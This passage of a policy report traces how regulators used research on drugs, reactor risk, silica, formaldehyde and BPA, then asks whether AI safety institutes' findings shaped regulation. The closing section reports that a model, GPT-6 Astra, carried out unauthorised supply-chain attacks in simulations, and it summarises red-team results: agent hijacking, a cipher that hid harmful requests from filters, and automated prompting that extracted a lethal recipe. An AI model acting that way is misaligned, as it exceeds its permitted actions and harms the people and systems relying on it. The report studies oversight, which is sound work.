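In each case, the FDA needed the findings to advise patients and decide which products could stay on sale, so its scientists didn't have to find someone to use their results afterward. Most NRC research starts with a request from a licensing office, which has a similar effect, but in the FDA cases the demand came from an emergency.

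The scientists could also get the drugs they needed to test. They had contaminated heparin to compare with clean heparin, and the FDA asked ranitidine manufacturers to send samples. In both cases the FDA published its test methods, so companies and foreign regulators could check the results themselves. Regulators elsewhere used similar methods on ranitidine and also found low levels of NDMA, which made the FDA's criticism of Valisure much more convincing.

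Two successful cases can't prove that these conditions were necessary. Both also had unusual advantages, since the question was urgent and a chemical test could mostly answer it. Nuclear safety is a harder case. In 1975, American regulators had a new way of estimating the risk of accidents and legal powers over every reactor in the country, but they took more than 20 years to use the method routinely in their decisions.

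### How to estimate the risk of a reactor accident

In the early 1970s, American regulators mostly judged reactors against a fixed list of possible accidents. The best known was a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Operators had to show that a plant's safety systems could cope with each accident even if one important component failed. The method was cautious, but it didn't show which accidents were most likely and gave too little weight to several small failures happening together.

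In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with a problem, such as a power cut, and trace what could happen next. They estimate the chance that each safety system fails, then multiply the chances along each path that ends in damage to the reactor's core. The sum across all paths is the plant's yearly risk of core damage.

Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. It has two emergency diesel generators, and either is enough to run the cooling pumps. Each has a 2% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that engineers can't restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this path is:

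0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year, or once in 500,000 years.

But the generators may not fail independently. They might share a bad batch of fuel, or a mechanic might have made the same mistake on both. If the chance of such a shared fault is 0.001, the chance of losing both generators rises to about 0.0014. The frequency of core damage becomes 0.000007 per year, or about once in 143,000 years. The shared fault accounts for most of the risk, even though it is the rarest fault. A plant owner who learned this might have different mechanics service the two generators instead of buying a third.

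The method's main weakness is that analysts often have to estimate shared faults from little data, because these faults are rare, whereas power cuts are common enough to count. In the example, an analyst who put the shared fault at 0.003 would get 0.000017 per year, more than twice as high, without making an arithmetic mistake.

### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the first full study of this kind in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, led a team that included commission staff and outside contractors. They studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

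Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was higher than many engineers had assumed, but the team expected most meltdowns to do little harm to the public. They also found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks did.

Most people paid more attention to the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from fires, air crashes and meteorites. This made the study look like an argument for nuclear power, and critics pointed out that the agency behind it had been promoting the industry. The comparison was meant to help settle a public argument about whether nuclear power was safe enough, and no licensing decision depended on it.

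In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that the basic method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it thought the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers, and it couldn't say whether the estimates were too high or too low. Among other things, it criticised the treatment of shared faults, and it found the calculations very hard to follow and the executive summary a poor guide to the rest of the study.

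In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It accepted the criticism of the numbers more readily than the advice to use the method. Staff had little reason to base decisions on a technique the commissioners had just publicly criticised.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. It was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had warned was more likely than a large pipe break. The team hadn't predicted this particular accident, and the reactor was a different make from the two in its study. Both the presidential commission on the accident and the NRC's special inquiry called for more work on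 the chances of different accidents.

### Nineteen more years

Regulators first used probabilistic risk assessment on specific problems. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cope for a set period without outside power or their main emergency generators. The Reactor Safety Study and later work had shown that such a blackout could be an important part of a plant's total risk. Because a blackout could stop all the electric pumps at once, the need for a rule was clear even to people who didn't trust estimates of the whole plant's risk.

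In 1986 the NRC also adopted safety goals against which risk estimates could be compared. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. Two years later the commission used its legal powers to make every plant's owner look for ways the plant was vulnerable to severe accidents. Most owners did this with a probabilistic assessment. The commission then had studies of more than 100 reactors, where before it had detailed estimates for only a few, and many more engineers had learned how to do them. In 1990 government researchers published a new study of five plants that dealt with uncertainty much more openly than Rasmussen's team had.

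In August 1995 the commissioners adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. It was meant to complement the older engineering rules, not replace them. In July 1998, 23 years after the Reactor Safety Study, the agency issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 on how plant owners should use risk estimates when they asked to change the terms of their licences.

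Suppose the owner in the blackout example wants to take generators out of service for longer repairs, which raises each one's chance of being unavailable from 2% to 3%. The chance of losing both becomes 0.03 × 0.03, plus 0.001 for a shared fault, or 0.0019. The yearly chance of core damage from this path rises from 7 to 9.5 in a million, an increase of 2.5 in a million. Under the guide, the NRC will generally consider an increase between 1 and 10 in a million if the plant's total chance of core damage is below 100 in a million per year. It considers smaller increases more readily and normally rejects larger ones. The owner must also show that the plant keeps enough backup systems and safety margins.

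This history fits the drug cases fairly well. The government could study reactors from the start, so access wasn't the obstacle. But in 1975 no NRC official was waiting for the answer, and even expert reviewers struggled to follow the calculations. Adoption sped up once the agency had safety goals to apply, a clearer method, and assessments from nearly every plant.

These conditions explain only part of the delay. The heparin tests replaced tests that had obviously failed, and the FDA could use the new results as it had used the old ones. Probabilistic assessment required engineers to change how they thought about safety and to accept estimates of events that might never have happened. Some feared that owners would use favourable numbers to argue for weaker protection. It took a serious accident to overcome much of the resistance.

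The method became routine partly because the regulated companies wanted it. By the 1990s, plant owners were looking for ways to cut costs, and they could use risk estimates to show that some expensive requirements did little for safety. The guide gave them a way to make that case. This also made the quality of their estimates more important. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first standard for judging that quality in 2002, four years after the NRC issued the guide.

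## When was good evidence produced but not used?

In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommended a new limit on silica dust in American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces workplace rules, adopted essentially the same limit in 2016. Government scientists also studied formaldehyde and bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, for years with little effect on American rules. The three delays had different causes.

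### Silica dust, from 1974 to 2016

Silica is a mineral in sand, stone and concrete. Workers who cut, grind or drill these materials breathe in fine particles that scar the lungs, causing silicosis, which has no cure. Silica can also cause lung cancer and kidney disease. OSHA estimates that more than 2.3 million Americans may breathe the dust at work, most of them in construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018).

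Congress created NIOSH and OSHA in the same 1970 Act but put NIOSH in the health department and OSHA in the Department of Labor, so the researchers and the rule-makers answer to different cabinet secretaries.

In 1971, OSHA took its first silica limits from older rules for federal contractors. Those rules went back to a 1929 study of granite cutters in Vermont, and a review of that study had noted that its limit didn't prevent silicosis. In modern units, the 1971 limits were about 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air in most industries and 250 in construction. When NIOSH recommended a limit of 50, OSHA asked the public that same year whether it should write a new standard, but it didn't go on to propose one.

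In 1989 OSHA tried to save time by updating its limits for hundreds of substances in a single rule. For silica it kept the figure of about 100 for most industries, and in 1992 it proposed extending that to construction. A federal appeals court then threw out the whole 1989 rule, because OSHA hadn't shown for each substance that workers faced a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it as far as feasible. The 1971 silica limits stayed in force for another 24 years.

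OSHA put silica on its regulatory agenda in 1997, and labor secretaries from both parties kept it there. *Status of Regulatory Efforts*, an online timeline of the rule, lists public meetings in 1999 and 2000 and a draft that went to a panel of small businesses in December 2003. In February 2011, OSHA sent its proposal to the White House budget office for a review that should have taken 90 days. The proposal was still there almost two years later, according to WFDD's *silica rule changes delayed while workers face health risks*.

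The review took two and a half years, and the government didn't release its correspondence about the review. Celeste Monforton, a public health lecturer who tracked the rule, told Safety+Health's *Washington Update* that no other proposed rule had spent so long under review.

OSHA proposed the silica rule in September 2013 and issued the final version in March 2016. It expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year, and put the annual benefits at $8.7 billion and the cost to employers at about $1 billion. A coalition of construction trade associations put the cost at $4.9 billion. An industry panel argued that the old limits were working, since annual silicosis deaths had fallen by nearly 90% between 1968 and 2010. Government health experts replied that many of the earlier victims had probably breathed the dust before 1971, and that fewer people now worked in heavy industry. Employers and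 unions both challenged the rule, and a court upheld it in December 2017.

Written testimony to the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) estimated in 2012 that the delay would cause nearly 2,500 deaths by 2015. The estimate was based on an earlier OSHA figure of 60 preventable deaths a year, about a tenth of the figure in the final rule.

### How much did the split between the agencies matter?

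OSHA's other standards were slow too. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of seven years and nine months. That average excludes standards OSHA hadn't finished, including the one for silica, so it probably understates how long the process took.

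Experts and officials gave GAO three main reasons, one of which was the courts. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because OSHA hadn't first found that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing rules. OSHA now generally needs a numerical risk assessment for each health standard. Judges also examine its evidence more strictly than that of most agencies.

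Another reason good evidence went unused was the growing number of procedures OSHA had to follow, many of them economic tests. OSHA has to show that employers can meet a new standard, technically and financially, in every industry it affects. Its staff or contractors usually visit workplaces to find out, but only where the employer lets them in. Getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year. Consulting a small-business panel adds about eight months.

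The third reason was politics. The officials who run OSHA typically stay for about three years, and new ones tend to change its priorities. A new standard usually has about five full-time staff, but in the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 on a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries. Work on other standards suffered, and Congress then overturned the rule.

The separation between OSHA and NIOSH caused some delay. OSHA used NIOSH's advice case by case, and the two agencies had separately assessed the risks of the same hazard, a form of chromium. OSHA officials thought that sharing this work could save several months per standard, but a standard took 93 months on average. On silica, however, the agencies had worked closely, and OSHA used years of NIOSH engineers' research on dust control.

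GAO nevertheless made closer cooperation its only formal recommendation, partly because most of the other remedies needed new laws. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that Michael Silverstein, a professor of occupational health, objected at the hearing that the two agencies had been working together for 40 years and that more cooperation wouldn't fix the process.

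OSHA and NIOSH were just as separate in 1972, yet OSHA issued an asbestos standard less than four months after receiving NIOSH's recommendation, as *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes. The standard at first allowed two and a half times the concentration NIOSH recommended, and OSHA switched to the recommended figure in 1976. But OSHA had to act quickly because it had issued an emergency asbestos limit in December 1971, and the law gave it six months to replace that with a permanent one. It also didn't yet face the benzene ruling or most of the later procedures.

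### Miners waited even longer

Miners got the stricter silica limit in 2024, eight years after other workers, even though their regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, has several advantages over OSHA. NIOSH has a research group that works only on mining. The regulator's inspectors know the industry well because they visit every underground mine several times a year, and judges review its rules less strictly. The miners' longer wait suggests that distance from the scientists was not the main problem.

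Coal companies have hardly had to follow the rule. *As black lung surges in Appalachia, Trump administration halts enforcement* (Frazier, 2026) reported in October that the government wasn't enforcing it. On 10 November the mining regulator proposed a replacement. Radmacher (2026), writing for the campaign group Appalachian Voices, calls the proposal a rollback in *Trump-Vance admin’s proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections*. The administration itself calls it "deregulatory", according to *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections* (Myers, 2026).

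NIOSH had published new evidence only three months earlier. It had found black lung, a disease caused by coal and silica dust, in about 32% of long-serving underground coal miners in Central Appalachia. According to the advocacy report *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), that was the highest rate since 1978 and more than 60% above the one NIOSH reported in 2018. Miners choose whether to be X-rayed, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The increase is still hard to dismiss, and thinner coal seams, which force miners to cut through more rock, are a plausible explanation.

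The paper came out on 4 August. About a week later, the White House finished reviewing the plan to replace the silica rule (Northey and Bogardus, 2026, *White House completes review of black lung dust rule*).

### NIOSH loses its staff and gets them back

On 1 April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to 90% of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees, according to *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026) by AIHA, a professional association for workplace health specialists. OSHA relies heavily on NIOSH's research but is in a different department. The layoffs were a much more serious consequence of this split than a few months of duplicated work.

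In May a federal judge ordered the government to bring back NIOSH staff and continue the lung disease screening that mining law requires for miners. The health secretary said 328 people had returned, according to ASSP's *NIOSH reinstatements a critical step forward for worker safety*. The EPA's research office closed that year. The laws behind it required research only in general terms, so they gave a judge less to enforce.

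In January 2026 the department revoked all the remaining notices. UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* reports about 873 restored positions. In February Congress gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the year, rejecting the administration's proposed cut, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*.

The black lung study shows that NIOSH is working again, but it may not be back to full strength. Its parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was still slow to hire in October after losing 30% of its workforce, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). NIOSH's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats are projected to take control of both chambers of Congress. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) predicts that Democrats will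 look more closely at both agencies' budgets and priorities.

### Formaldehyde and the EPA's hazard assessments

Regulators did not have to use values from IRIS, the EPA's chemical assessment programme, but many did. So companies had good reason to contest an assessment before it was final.

Formaldehyde is a gas that manufacturers use to make wood glues, plastics and preservatives. The EPA began revising its assessment of the gas in the late 1990s. In 2009 David Vitter, a senator from Louisiana, blocked the appointment of a new head of EPA research until the agency agreed to have the National Academies, which advise the government on science, review the revised assessment. The draft, released in June 2010, linked formaldehyde to cancers of the nose and throat and to leukaemia.

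In April 2011, the National Academies' committee accepted that formaldehyde could cause cancer in the nose and upper throat, where the gas first touches the body. It wasn't persuaded by the EPA's argument about leukaemia. Formaldehyde reacts so quickly that little of what people inhale seems to get beyond the airways, and the draft didn't properly explain how the gas could harm bone marrow.

The committee's broader complaint was that readers of the roughly 1,000-page draft couldn't easily tell how the EPA's staff had chosen studies, judged their quality or weighed those that disagreed. Other IRIS assessments had similar faults, so the committee added a chapter on how to improve the whole programme. It also said that the EPA shouldn't delay the formaldehyde assessment while making those changes.

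The National Toxicology Program, a partnership of three federal research bodies including NIOSH, moved faster. In June 2011 it listed formaldehyde as a known human carcinogen and included leukaemia in its reasons. A second committee of the National Academies supported that listing in 2014. Wolfe, Walker and colleagues (2026) write in *The National Toxicology Program* that the list appears in a report that Congress requires and that federal and state agencies use. The list names hazards but doesn't specify how much exposure is too much, which regulators still needed to know.

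EPA staff had nearly finished a revised assessment of formaldehyde by early 2018, but the agency's leaders suspended the work that year. It resumed in 2021. The National Academies reviewed a new draft in 2023 and this time found that the evidence supported the draft's main conclusions, though they asked for clearer explanations. The EPA published the final version in August 2024, 14 years after the first draft. It concluded that inhaling formaldehyde causes myeloid leukaemia and two cancers of the nose and throat.

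The cancer estimate had changed surprisingly little. In 1991 the EPA had calculated that breathing one microgram of formaldehyde per cubic metre of air for a lifetime would cause up to 13 extra cases of cancer per million people. The new figure was about 11. The assessment also set a level of seven micrograms for harm other than cancer, such as asthma. At that level the lifetime cancer risk would be up to:

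7 × 11 = 77 extra cases per million people.

Chemical companies objected that the air in many homes contains more than seven micrograms of formaldehyde. They also disputed the assumption that some cancer risk remains at even the lowest exposures. They argued that formaldehyde causes cancer by repeatedly damaging cells in the nose, so a concentration too low to irritate the nose should be safe. Some independent scientists find this plausible for nasal cancer.

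In January 2025, shortly before the change of president, the EPA's chemicals office used the assessment to find that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to health. The law requires the agency to write restrictions after such a finding. But in December 2025, under new leadership, the EPA proposed basing its calculations on irritation instead, which would nearly double the concentration it treats as safe. Two senior officials in the chemicals office had previously worked for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association.

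In April 2026, an order to review decisions based on IRIS values cast further doubt on the assessment. The EPA had already closed the research office that produced it.

### Bisphenol A: one set of rats, two conclusions

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in some hard plastics and can linings, and small amounts get into food. It weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. By about 2010, many university laboratories had reported that tiny doses affected animals, while large studies designed for regulators had mostly found no such effects. The FDA, which decides whether food packaging may contain BPA, gave more weight to the large studies.

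In 2012 the National Toxicology Program and the FDA's toxicology centre began a joint project called CLARITY-BPA to combine the two kinds of research. The FDA's scientists bred and dosed the rats and ran a large conventional study. They also gave animals or tissue from the same experiment to 14 university teams. The teams didn't know which dose each animal had received until they handed in their data.

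Staff gave each pregnant rat a daily dose of 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 micrograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight, through a tube into the stomach. They then dosed the pups directly, some until weaning at three weeks old and others for up to two years. One comparison group received no BPA, and two others received a synthetic oestrogen to check that these rats responded to hormones.

The FDA's scientists followed "good laboratory practice", a set of rules on equipment and records that lets outsiders reconstruct a study. They recorded standard outcomes such as body weight, organ damage and tumours. The university teams examined things that regulators' studies often leave out, including brain structure, behaviour, the ovaries and gene activity.

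The FDA's scientists found few differences between the rats dosed with BPA and the undosed rats, and no consistent pattern. The most awkward result was that females given the lowest dose, and only until weaning, developed more mammary tumours than the undosed rats, while females on higher doses did not. The scientists thought this was probably due to chance. When the draft came out in February 2018, the FDA said the findings supported its view that the approved uses of BPA were safe.

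Several university teams concluded the opposite. They reported changes in the brain, ovaries and prostate, often at 2.5 micrograms and sometimes not at higher doses.

Toxicologists normally expect a larger dose to have a larger effect, so an effect that appears only at the lowest dose looks like a chance result. Chance results are also common in a study this big. With 1,000 comparisons and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, scientists should expect about 50 false alarms. The university scientists replied that a larger dose of a hormone doesn't always have a larger effect, because a high dose can shut down the response that a low dose triggers. They also thought it unlikely that several laboratories would find effects at the same low dose by chance.

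The two sides also disagreed about what counts as harm. A change in a gene's activity may be an early sign of disease or may mean nothing. Critics of the FDA's study added that feeding rats through a tube is stressful, and that an earlier FDA experiment had found BPA in rats that weren't supposed to receive any.

Wolfe and colleagues list CLARITY among the National Toxicology Program's notable collaborations. The partners had agreed on the animals, the doses and the blinding, but not on how to decide between conflicting results, so each side could interpret the data much as it had interpreted the earlier studies.

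### How Europe reached a much lower limit

In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority considered 4 micrograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day to be safe. In April 2023 it cut that to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. The EPA's figure, which IRIS published in 1988, is 50 micrograms, or 250,000 times the new European limit.

CLARITY was among the evidence, but the decisive result came from a different study, in mice. BPA had increased the number of Th17 cells, which are immune cells that take part in inflammation. The authority estimated that 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day would be an equivalent dose in people. It then divided by 50, to allow for differences between species and between individuals and for gaps in the evidence:

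8.2 ÷ 50 = 0.16, which it rounded to 0.2 nanograms.

Its panel had judged more than 800 studies against the same quality criteria and did not require them to follow good laboratory practice, so university research counted for more than it had at the FDA. The panel also accepted a rise in immune cells as a sign of possible harm, without waiting for proof that the animals became ill.

Many European experts thought the panel's limit was too strict. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment didn't accept that the immune cells were a reliable sign of disease, and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with the panel. But even the German figure was 20 times stricter than the 2015 European limit. In December 2024 the European Commission banned BPA from materials that touch food, and most products had until July 2026 to comply.

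### Why the findings went unused

OSHA never had to explain why it wasn't following NIOSH's advice on silica. Under mining law, however, if NIOSH formally recommends a rule, the regulator has 60 days to propose it, refer it to an advisory committee, or publish its reasons for doing neither. In 1995, NIOSH sent the mining regulator a recommendation on coal dust that repeated its advice on silica. The regulator did respond, but it took 29 years to adopt the silica limit. A duty to respond gives outsiders an answer they can challenge, but the regulator can meet that duty by referring the recommendation to a committee.

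Deadlines seem to work better. Congress or the courts set them for nine of the 58 standards GAO studied. Those nine took about four and a half years on average, roughly half as long as the others, although Congress had also exempted some of them from the usual procedures.

The scientists studying BPA disagreed about how to interpret the data, so a deadline wouldn't have settled their argument. Disputes like that are easier to resolve before an experiment, when nobody knows which side a rule will favour. The CLARITY partners could have specified in advance which outcomes mattered most and what size of effect would count as harm, which would have left them fewer results to argue about.

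Procedures delayed the silica rule more than anything else, and opponents of a rule can use them to delay it further. The White House can easily hold a proposal in review when no time limit is enforced, and neither the White House nor OSHA had to say publicly that it disagreed with the science. But the procedures also let small firms point out costs that officials have missed, and OSHA's exhaustive preparation must have helped the silica rule survive its court challenge.

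Politics mattered most in the formaldehyde and miners cases. In both, regulators had already started to act on the evidence when a new administration changed course. With better studies or quicker procedures, regulators might have finished the rules sooner, but a later government could still have proposed to weaken them.

Regulators are sometimes right not to use a finding. The EPA's case on leukaemia had serious gaps in 2010, and a rule based on it might well have failed in court. The FDA can reasonably say that scattered effects in one group of rats don't justify banning a material that keeps canned food safe. But when evidence is weak, a regulator can say what is missing and pay for the research. The National Academies gave the EPA that kind of criticism in 2011, and it led to a better assessment, while suspending the work in 2018 did not.

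The delay over silica is hard to blame on weak evidence. *Relationship between cumulative silica exposure and silicosis* points out that OSHA's estimates of the risk varied enormously. Among workers exposed for 45 years to 100 micrograms per cubic metre, the old limit in most industries, OSHA expected between 60 and 773 in every 1,000 to develop silicosis. But even the lowest estimate meant that 6% of these workers would get an incurable disease from a legal level of exposure.

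## Has anyone with regulatory power used AI safety institutes' findings?

AI developers have used the institutes' findings many times, mostly to fix weak safeguards. Use by a public authority is much harder to show. British regulators can't refuse a frontier model, whatever the tests show. American officials have restricted particular models but kept most of their evidence secret. The European Commission has both scientists and legal powers, but it has combined them longest in regulating social media platforms.

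### What developers fixed

In July 2025 OpenAI gave the US centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and run software for its user. The testers found two ordinary security flaws, which seemed harmless because OpenAI had other protections. But when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reported in September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

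The UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. Its staff sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI said it had responded by making engineering fixes and retraining some of its filters.

Anthropic described its work with the two institutes that month. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic gave government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The researchers found, for example, that a cipher could hide a harmful request from the filters. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

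The UK institute has continued to attack models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes how the institute's testers sent thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, and eventually got a recipe. They also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours.

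The accounts from September 2025 are fairly convincing, because the companies gave technical details and admitted to weaknesses in their own products. But developers benefit from looking responsible, and the institutes have to justify their budgets. An outsider would need test results from before and after a fix to know how much it had helped.

Ministers give less detail. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that developers had dealt with a "large number" of vulnerabilities before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was answering a question about how the institute learns of AI incidents in critical infrastructure such as power and water. He said it exchanges information with developers and shares its insights with government departments, but didn't describe a system for reporting incidents.

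*Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), reported that the institute and the security company Gray Swan had found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That figure seems to count successful attacks in a public competition, many of which could have used the same weakness. It also does not show how many of the problems were fixed.

The institute's parent department, DSIT, reports mostly on the institute's size and activity. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, the department said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). DSIT has set aside £240 million for the institute over four years. The department called the Frontier AI Trends Report a key achievement.

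The department does list the institute's work under a wider goal called "technology you can trust". But the goal's only key indicator is the share of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content online, which was 66% in mid-2025. That figure could stay the same whether the institute prevented a disaster or achieved nothing.

### Has a finding delayed a release?

These findings have changed what customers receive in a limited sense, because developers have fixed safeguards before launch. Perhaps the most serious example comes from the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, which cites *The Economist*. The institute found weaknesses related to biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launching the model.

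None of these accounts mentions a developer postponing a launch because of a government finding. This may never have happened, since developers can add a filter in days and may not have needed to delay. But a company that did delay would have little reason to tell its customers why, and the institute might have agreed to keep the reason confidential.

In Britain, little has to happen after the institute reports a finding. On 28 September 2026 the institute, which calls itself AISI, published a finding that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, more often than the company's earlier models. Although this behaviour was serious, no British official had to decide whether customers could keep using the model, and OpenAI could choose its own response. The EPA, by contrast, could withhold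 Volkswagen's certificates until the company explained its emissions.

### Warnings to British banks

Financial regulators have the strongest documented interest in the subject. The institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber security. The range of financial firms whose conduct the FCA supervises is among the widest of any regulator in Europe, and the Bank supervises the largest firms.

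According to the statement on the FCA's website, current models can already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and they work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. The authorities told boards to understand the risk and firms to fix weaknesses faster, check their suppliers' software and consider automated defences. They also warned about old systems that their makers no longer support.

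The joint statement doesn't name the AI Security Institute. It refers firms to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, and to an industry group on operational resilience. But a copy on a consultancy's website, Neopay's *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*, shows that the words "cyber capabilities" linked to an outside page. The authorities therefore had a source in mind, and the institute's April evaluation would have been a natural choice.

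If they did rely on that evaluation, they left out its main caution, that the tests had shown a threat only to small, weakly defended company systems. A bank should have much better defences.

The institute could also have influenced the banks indirectly. It has worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use frontier models, and the financial authorities tell firms to follow the NCSC's guidance. A test result could pass from the institute to the NCSC and then to a bank's security team without the institute being named. Both relationships are public, but they don't show that any particular finding reached a bank this way.

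Even a direct citation in the May statement would not count as regulatory use, because the authorities said they didn't intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) agrees that the statement created no new requirements, but calls it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. Those rules are binding, so it would count if the FCA later punished a bank for ignoring the threat and used the institute's results to show that the bank should have known about it.

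In July the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system, each warned of the risks that frontier models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* (Hodge, 2026) reported that the FCA thought firms' existing controls couldn't keep up. In November the FCA, the Bank and its supervisory arm published practices for dealing with attackers who exploit new flaws sooner. These are also non-binding, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

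The FCA also has its own evidence. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws examples of good and poor practice from supervising firms, talking to the industry and running an AI Lab, where firms can try out their systems. This evidence concerns what banks do with AI, while the institute knows more about what the models can do, so the two bodies' work could complement each other well.

In early 2026, two British regulators acted more directly against an AI product. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened investigations after Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people. Users had already made and shared these images, so the regulators didn't need a laboratory to discover the problem, though an institute that tests models before release might have warned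 of it earlier.

### The missing British law

Britain has no law that imposes duties on frontier developers based on their models' capabilities. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won the election, the King's Speech said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation. More than two years later, the institute still depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

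The government has legislated on narrower problems. DSIT lists measures to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act and to ban apps that make fake nude pictures. In November 2025 ministers also proposed letting approved testers check whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Without such permission, a tester who produced this material could be committing a crime. The proposal would remove that legal obstacle, but it covers only one kind of harm and doesn't give the AI Security Institute general access to models.

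The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced the same month, could give the institute's findings a more useful role in regulation. It covers essential services such as energy, water and healthcare, and would make their critical suppliers meet security standards and report incidents. A regulator enforcing those standards would need to know what attackers can do with the latest models. It could then demand better defences from a water company even though it had no power over the model's developer.

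The institute's methods could also become the basis for a qualification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help write the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks the competence of testing firms, could then certify those that meet them. If the government bought only from certified firms, the institute's methods would become close to expected practice. The institute could build on its Inspect software, which several other countries' institutes already use. But certifying testers would go beyond the institute's current job, which ministers would have to expand.

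### The White House's review

The American review of new models is officially voluntary, but it comes closer to a decision about a product than anything in Britain does. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and the Office of the National Cyber Director holds the framework. In heavily redacted emails released in September, Marcus found that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, also took part.

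It is less clear who does the testing. The US centre can work in classified settings, so the NSA may rely on the centre's scientists or work beside them, but it may also mostly do without them.

The government also hasn't said publicly what happens after a bad result. Because the review isn't a licensing requirement, a developer could in principle release the model anyway. But officials have written to developers about which "trusted partners" may have early access, and a company will probably treat such a letter as binding, especially after the government put temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

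Those restrictions are the most important possible case of a regulator using either institute's findings. They were binding, applied to two named products, and came from the Commerce Department, which also houses the US centre. The department was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards, which the centre tests. It is unclear whether the centre's results helped persuade officials to act, and the worry could also have come from an intelligence agency or outside researchers.

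British officials had no power to stop GPT-6 Astra, so the institute's report couldn't have led them to do so, whatever undisclosed documents might show. American officials, by contrast, have made decisions about individual models, and some of their undisclosed evidence may have come from the centre. If so, the centre has been more influential than it appears.

The secrecy also makes it impossible to judge whether officials used the evidence well. A good test might have led them to a sensible restriction, or they might have wanted the restriction for other reasons and found a test to support it, as agencies sometimes do with citations.

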